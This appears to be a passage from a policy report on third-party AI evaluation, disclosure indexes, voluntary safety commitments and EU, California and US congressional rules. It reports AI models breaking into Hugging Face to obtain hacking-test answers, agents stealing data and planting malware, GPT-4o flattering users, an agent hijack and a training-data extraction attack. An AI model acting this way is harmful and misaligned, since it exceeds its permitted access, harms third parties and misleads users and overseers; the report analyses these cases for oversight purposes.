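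A developer can choose to publish only the results that make its model look good. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's coding results but nothing on its hacking ability or safeguards. A buyer who wants the model for coding may not mind, particularly if any harm would fall on other people.

### What companies did about 179 reported risks

Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits, and three colleagues looked for evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, came out in November 2026. They narrowed down the published findings in stages:

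| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer, on a hazard that developers' own safety frameworks recognise | 211 |
| Results that also met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
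| Significant risks with no specific and proportionate company response on public record | 154 |

Companies had therefore documented an adequate response to only 25 of the 179 significant risks, or 14%.

The researchers defined a response strictly. The company had to take a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the step publicly and explicitly credit the finding. A general statement about taking safety seriously would not count, nor would a fix that the company never linked to the report.

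Companies may have acted on some of the other 154 risks (86%) without publicly saying so. They may keep quiet about a repair to avoid alerting attackers to the flaw, or to avoid admitting fault when someone might sue. They may also have found the problem themselves, or fixed it in the next model without mentioning who had reported it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 risks, the true response rate would be 57% (25 + 77 = 102 of 179). It is impossible to tell from the public record whether they did that or ignored all 154.

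The lack of a public record of repairs is a problem for self-regulation. Customers can't reward a repair they never hear about, or punish a company for ignoring a report when it may have fixed the problem privately. Companies also learn less about which of their rivals' repairs worked.

The study covers only findings that reached the public. Charnock and colleagues note that some evaluators' contracts contain an exit clause that lets the developer keep adverse findings private and disclose only that a review took place. The study also leaves out hazards that the companies' frameworks don't recognise, and companies may respond to those at a different rate.

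Governments reacted about as rarely as companies. The Belfer Center team found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### Faults that companies did repair

Some audits have clearly led companies to change their products. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within months.

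Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The first audit hadn't named Amazon or Kairos, and both did badly on the second. That suggests being named made a difference, although nobody knows how those two would have scored a year earlier. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so the companies named in the first may have improved more on this test than in general.

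Buolamwini and Gebru needed only black-box access. They published one simple, embarrassing number for each company alongside its competitors' numbers. The companies could improve their numbers by training on more varied faces. Few safety findings about language models are as easy to understand or act on.

Public complaints can work even faster when every customer sees the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it began to flatter users and praise their bad ideas. Users mocked it online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later admitted that before the release some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway, partly because users in a trial liked it.

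Private reports can lead to quick repairs too. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could take over the agent about half the time and impersonate the user on websites the user was logged in to. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the problem within one business day. A bug like this has a known cause and a clear test of whether the repair worked, and companies have a strong interest in fixing it.

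Other fixes block the reported attack but leave the underlying flaw. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, eventually began to print text from its training data, including people's contact details. OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from complying with such requests, but the researchers warned that blocking one attack did not remove the memorized text from the model. A study that counts companies' documented responses would count this one, whether or not other attacks could still extract the text.

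*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a way to check whether companies fix what is found. A company would have to document what it did about a finding and send its reasons to the outside assessor and to a body that oversees assessors. The assessor would then retest the system as people actually use it and check that the repair had not broken anything else.

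### Does ranking developers make them more open?

Public rankings put pressure on companies to disclose more, whether or not anyone has found a fault. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on.) The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each developer has disclosed, covering how it built the model, what the model can do, what risks it poses and how people use it. The score is the number of yes answers.

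| Edition | Developers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that a ranking can get companies to disclose more. The researchers asked developers to send in reports, and the average developer disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 questions. The fall in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed some questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But some developers already in the index also scored much lower. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

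IBM scored 95 for disclosure, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored between 31 and 46, and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Nearly all developers would have high scores if they behaved as in the five-developer example. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies in the middle want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

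Open weights did not guarantee a good score either. DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral had all published the weights of important models, but all scored below average. Developers were especially secretive about their training data and how people used their models, which outsiders cannot learn from the weights.

A disclosure score measures how much a developer publishes, not how safe its models are. A developer that publishes alarming test results can score higher than one with a safer model and no published results. Each question also counts equally, so disclosing something harmless can make up for saying nothing about a serious risk. The score is most useful to people who want to know what they can check, and much less useful to a customer choosing the safest model.

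### What companies promised in 2026

#### Their own safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how these frameworks work. A company names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, and promises to test its models for them. It also promises to guard a model's weights more closely and add safeguards for users if the model gets close to having one of these abilities.

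An AI company writes its own safety framework, runs the tests and usually decides whether its model has reached a threshold. It can also change the framework. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks, but with "weak teeth", as some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions. The institute did credit Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits. It campaigns for stricter control of AI, so one would expect it to be critical.

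#### The White House accord

In August 2026 the White House agreed with AI companies on a voluntary framework for vetting new models but refused to publish it, so outsiders can't hold the companies to its standards. Only companies that might take part would see the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller companies were unhappy about this (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

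The White House did publish its next agreement. On 29 September, President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and OpenAI's president. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor models' abilities and stop the models from hacking other systems.

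Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the White House published in December:

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
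| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company can meet every one of these deadlines without fixing any faults, because none of them requires the auditor to finish by a certain date, the company to publish the results, or anyone to act on those results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what it asks.

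The accord still improves on a company's private promises. Six competitors have made the same commitments with the same dates, so journalists can easily check in January who has hired an auditor. The text also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" when speaking to reporters.

#### A standards body like FINRA

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed setting up an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

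FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. It writes rules for them, inspects their firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires almost any firm that trades shares for the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

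An AI body set up by the companies alone would lack this legal backing. It could announce that a model had failed its tests or expel the developer, but the developer could still sell the model. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break competition law. The proposal's success therefore depends more on whether Congress makes membership compulsory than on how good the tests are.

FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernie Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment business outside FINRA's authority. An AI body that tested models only before their public release would similarly miss internal models, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

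| Arrangement | What happens to a company that breaks its promise |
|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Bad publicity, unless a law or contract gives the framework force; the company can also change it |
| White House accord | Bad publicity; no announced penalty |
| AI standards body without legal backing | Bad publicity, or expulsion from a body it can do without |
| FINRA | Fines, suspension, or exclusion from the business |

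### How much can governments leave to companies?

Supporters of light rules point to the speed of AI development. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2. A law that named a particular test could be out of date before it took effect. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological progress had helped make an earlier House report on AI obsolete, according to Duball. A company can react much faster than lawmakers can. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord.

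Companies also know their own systems best. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* accepts that this was a reasonable argument for letting them lead at first. A regulator who understands a model less well than its developer may demand expensive, irrelevant tests.

Rules that large companies can easily afford may also drive out small ones. Even a limited audit costs $300,000 at the lowest price Brundage and colleagues suggest. That is 15% of the budget of a start-up that spends $2 million a year, but a negligible share of OpenAI's. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has called the push for regulation an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which the leading companies shape the rules to protect their position.

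But the leading companies could do the same through their own standards body, so this argument applies equally to self-regulation. A law can exempt small developers or pay for their audits. The argument from speed supports flexible rules, not voluntary ones. A law could require developers to repair serious faults and prove that the repairs work, and leave a technical body to update the tests.

Experience in other industries suggests that penalties matter a lot. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme in which American chemical companies promised to pollute less. The programme had no real penalties at the time, and its members improved more slowly than companies that had not joined.

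After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects every plant and compares the results in front of the companies' chief executives. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits it with real gains in safety. The operators knew that one more accident could ruin the whole industry, and the institute had the backing of a government regulator that could shut down a plant.

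AI companies share some of that fear. The Hugging Face break-in embarrassed OpenAI, but it brought OpenAI's competitors to the White House too. But AI companies race each other far harder than nuclear operators did, because the company that releases a better model first can take its rivals' customers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in these "race dynamics" would reduce the harm.

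Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but can't change companies' behaviour on their own. They also need agreed ways to measure problems, people outside the company they can report failed tests to, and a rule that the company must fix what they find. Without these, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

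A more radical objection, made in the forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, is that evaluation lets companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, when companies should have to show that it is safe. Drug companies must prove that their drugs are safe before selling them. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a ban. People who think the technology could kill everyone may accept that, but then they are arguing mainly for a ban, not for better evaluation.

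### Seeing, understanding and power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the hope behind all these schemes in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that people who can see inside a system do not necessarily understand it, and that those who do may have no power to change it. If a company's faults become public and nothing happens, the public may become more cynical. A company can also publish so much that the important parts are hard to find. They recommend examining the whole system, including the people and institutions that run it, rather than only the software.

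Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. Those employees had better access than any outside auditor and understood the systems well, but they lacked the authority to make the company listen.

One reply is that most people don't need to understand the system themselves. Patients don't read clinical trial data, but they benefit because specialists do. Buolamwini and Gebru likewise reduced thousands of software decisions to a few numbers that newspaper readers could follow. This answers the objection, provided the specialists are independent and can get the access they need.

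Another reply is that information can itself give people power, because journalists, courts and lawmakers can't act on a fault they have never heard of. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and now faces a class-action lawsuit over it. Ananny and Crawford could accept this, because the information has an effect in this case only through a court that can order the company to pay.

In *A Question of Trust*, the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Transparency removes secrecy but may not reduce deception, and people may write more evasively when they know that everything they write will become public. An AI company that expects journalists and lawyers to read its safety reports has a reason to word them carefully and leave out its doubts.

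Supporters of openness can answer that outsiders catch such evasions only if companies publish claims that can be checked against the facts, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. O'Neill's argument is still a good guide to what companies should publish. A small firm can't judge a 200-page safety report, but it could use a short record showing that outsiders reported twelve serious faults in a model last year, the developer repaired ten, and someone else tested the repairs.

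## Do laws treat openness as a substitute for oversight?

Lawmakers can excuse developers who publish their models from some of the duties other developers have, or they can require developers of closed models to let someone else examine them. The European Union does both. California requires large developers to publish safety documents but doesn't require them to admit outside evaluators. Three proposals in the US Congress would create outside evaluations nationwide.

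### What the EU waives for open models

The EU's AI Act (2024) places duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Developers are exempt from some of these duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could do harm on a large scale.

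| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
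| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Letting developers release a model's weights instead of giving regulators documentation is an odd trade. The documentation covers how they trained and tested the model and where the data came from, and the weights reveal almost none of that. Regulators may therefore know less about how developers made an open model than about how they made a closed one.

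Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it restricts use to research or limits the number of users, so Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, which set a cap of 700 million monthly users, would fail.

The Act presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. A common estimate of that number is

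6 × weights used per token × training tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, released later that year, was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, but it uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit. The Commission can still classify a model below the limit as posing a systemic risk, for example because of its abilities. It will probably have to do this more often as developers learn to build strong models with less computing power.

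The exemption ends at this point because a developer can't recall published weights. According to the Act's introductory text, a developer may find it harder to take the necessary measures after an open release. So under the Act, openness doesn't substitute for oversight in the cases where a mistake would be most serious.

### Weights without data

In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse examined more than 45 text and image models. They found that many models developers called "open source" were open-weight at best, and accused many developers of withholding information about training data to avoid scrutiny. They call this open-washing.

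A developer can qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption without releasing any data. Singapore set a stricter standard in a 2024 framework. According to *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), under that framework an open-source model should come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it from scratch.

The Act requires open and closed developers alike to publish a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the websites they collected from, ranked by how much they took. Smaller companies can list fewer. A newspaper could use the summary to learn whether a developer had relied heavily on its articles. But nobody could search the summary for illegal images, as David Thiel searched LAION's list of addresses, or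 use it to check that the developer had told the truth.

### What companies publish when a rule rewards openness

Qiu and colleagues used game theory to work out how a developer might respond to rules like these. In their game, the developer chooses how open to make its AI model, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A second company then adapts the AI model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator sets a threshold, θ, and any developer below it pays a penalty, p, which can be the cost of the duties that open developers are exempt from.

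Opening a model costs the developer revenue, because it can't charge for what it gives away, and preparing the release takes work. In return it gains some reputation and saves on hosting. If all four amounts are for a fully open model, the developer prefers opening to staying closed when

p > θ × (lost revenue + release cost − reputation gained − hosting saved)

Suppose the amounts are 8, 5, 2 and 1, so that full openness would cost the developer 10 overall. With a threshold of 0.6, the penalty has to exceed 6 to make the developer comply. A developer facing a penalty of 7 will therefore open its model to exactly 0.6. If the regulator then raises the threshold to 0.8, complying costs 8, so the developer goes back to a closed model and pays the 7, which means the stricter definition of "open" has reduced openness.

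Regulation can help both companies when the original model is weak. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, without regulation, the developer keeps its model closed and each company has a payoff of about 0.048. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer opens the model, the second company improves it much more, and the payoffs rise to 0.058 for the developer and 0.109 for the second company. The developer of a strong model has much more to lose by opening it, so it may pay the penalty instead. If both the threshold and the penalty are too high, it may not release the model at all.

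The duties the EU waives are mostly paperwork, which costs a leading developer very little compared with its revenue. The exemption is so unlikely to matter to OpenAI that it probably won't persuade the company to release the weights of its best models, and models with systemic risk don't qualify anyway. A smaller developer might well publish to avoid the paperwork, which would give it a reason to release its weights but withhold its data.

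The game leaves out safety risks and treats openness as a single quantity. It is useful for predicting how companies will react to a threshold, but it can't show where the threshold should be.

### What closed developers must show in Europe

Companies can use the EU's code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. By August 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the whole code, xAI had signed only its safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

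Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer".** The company can skip the outside evaluation if the model poses no more risk than one that has already met the code's standards.
- **Nobody suitable is available.** The company must have looked early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

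The second exception could matter a lot, because so few organisations do this work and the company judges whether they are qualified.

After the release, the company should give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and the version with the fewest safeguards, including the models' written reasoning. It can provide this access online, on its own premises or by publishing the weights. Here the code does accept openness in place of a private arrangement, which is reasonable because evaluators with the weights can run the model however they like.

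#### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an online interface or other technical means, including source code. If the evaluation finds problems, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market.

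A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, by contrast, risks only bad publicity if it turns down a request from an evaluator it invited.

The first real test may come from formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open them as soon as that month, after the break-ins by the companies' AI agents. According to the news site The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

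The companies may have a good defence, because the Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall under this exclusion. The argument looks weaker for OpenAI because, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, one of the models involved was already public. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has strong powers over models that outsiders can already test and much weaker powers over the rest.

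### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's limit, and has no exemption for open weights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most to do:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
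- When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved.
- They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

The law doesn't require a developer to give any outside evaluator access, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. It can also remove trade secrets from what it publishes. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

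Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident counts if

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, or gets into them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
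- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

OpenAI probably had no duty to report that its models broke into another company's systems while trying to get the answers to a hacking test. Nobody died or was injured, and there was no sign of comparable damage. The remaining ground for requiring a report would be deception, and a prosecutor would have to show both that the models had deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour revealed a higher risk of catastrophe.

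The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a draft federal bill whose broader definition doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. A break-in without injuries might therefore count. But the draft leaves out deception, which may be the best early warning of the four.

Freedman and Hadfield note that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic's models had stolen data from one organisation and planted malware in another. A wider duty to report wouldn't have helped in Anthropic's case, because the company didn't notice the break-ins when they happened, and someone would have had to check its logs to find them.

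New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The proposals differ in who would check the models and when.

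| | FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff |
| With what access | Enough to judge whether the company's safety framework works | Enough to support a decision before release | A place inside the company, with tests before staff or customers use a model |
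| After a bad result | The government can block the model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | The developer can't release the model without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block the release; the model must meet government standards |
| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft, published 2 December |

The original FRONTIER Act had Republican sponsors, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would have required yearly audits by licensed outside auditors subject to conflict-of-interest rules, and set fines of up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner on that bill, has not formally joined the revised version. SAFE is the only one of the three current proposals with a Republican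 backer.

The timing of the checks matters as much as who does them. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so a check just before release would have come too late, and a yearly audit might have found the problem months afterwards. Of the three, SAFE comes closest to covering such a case, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. They could still miss an escape during the company's own earlier tests, unless they were watching those too.

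SAFE also has the strongest measures for responding to a bad result. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast a model's abilities grow. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties for violations. The power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the proposal's biggest problem.

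None of this is close to becoming law. Any bill the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How independent are the government's own testers?

The SAFE proposal depends heavily on government evaluators, and there is already concern about their independence. CAISSI, the centre that tested GLM-5.2, belongs to the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the headline linked this to concerns about independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

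The White House has also negotiated a voluntary accord with the leading American companies and has a political interest in its success. An official who reports to the White House may be more hesitant to publish a damaging result about one of those companies than about a Chinese one. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. Outsiders can repeat the centre's tests of open-weight models, which gives some protection, but they can't repeat its tests of an unreleased American model.

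The SAFE proposal would make the centre's independence from the White House more important, because the centre would also gain the power to limit how fast a company's models improve. Congress could protect that independence by giving the centre's director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish results by a set date. The private verifiers in the other two bills would be more independent of the White House, but they could be too dependent on the companies if the companies choose and pay them.

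### Are such rules worth the burden?

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory, independent audits. The low rate of documented responses in the Belfer Center's study supports their argument. A law could require companies to reply to every serious finding, which would at least show whether they had quietly fixed those with no documented response.

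A badly written law can also fail to provide oversight. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of AI hiring tools and publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law covers a tool only if it strongly influences the hiring decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law as an example of rules too narrow to change behaviour much.

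Compliance costs could drive out small developers, which is a good argument against applying one set of rules to everyone, but the main American proposals are aimed at very large models. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, so at $2 an hour per chip, 10^26 calculations would cost about $140 million. A limited audit at $300,000 would add about 0.2%.

The limit will catch smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, so lawmakers will need to revise it. They also have to be careful about firms that adapt other people's models. The July FRONTIER bill counts both the original training and later substantial changes toward the limit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A start-up that substantially changed a huge open-weight model could therefore cross the limit mostly with computing that somebody else paid for. PolicyRisk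 reports that the bill targets developers with revenue above $50 million, which would spare most start-ups. Under the Commission's guidelines, by contrast, a firm that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power.

Some legal duties are nearly impossible for developers who publish their models' weights. They can't monitor private copies or switch those copies off when a regulator orders it. If a law made these developers liable for everything a stranger's modified copy did, many would stop publishing weights, and independent researchers would lose the models they can study most freely.

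But the same facts make testing before release more important for open models. Lawmakers could require the same outside tests for open and closed models before release. Afterwards, they could ask developers of open models to do only what is still possible, such as publishing warnings and responding to fault reports.
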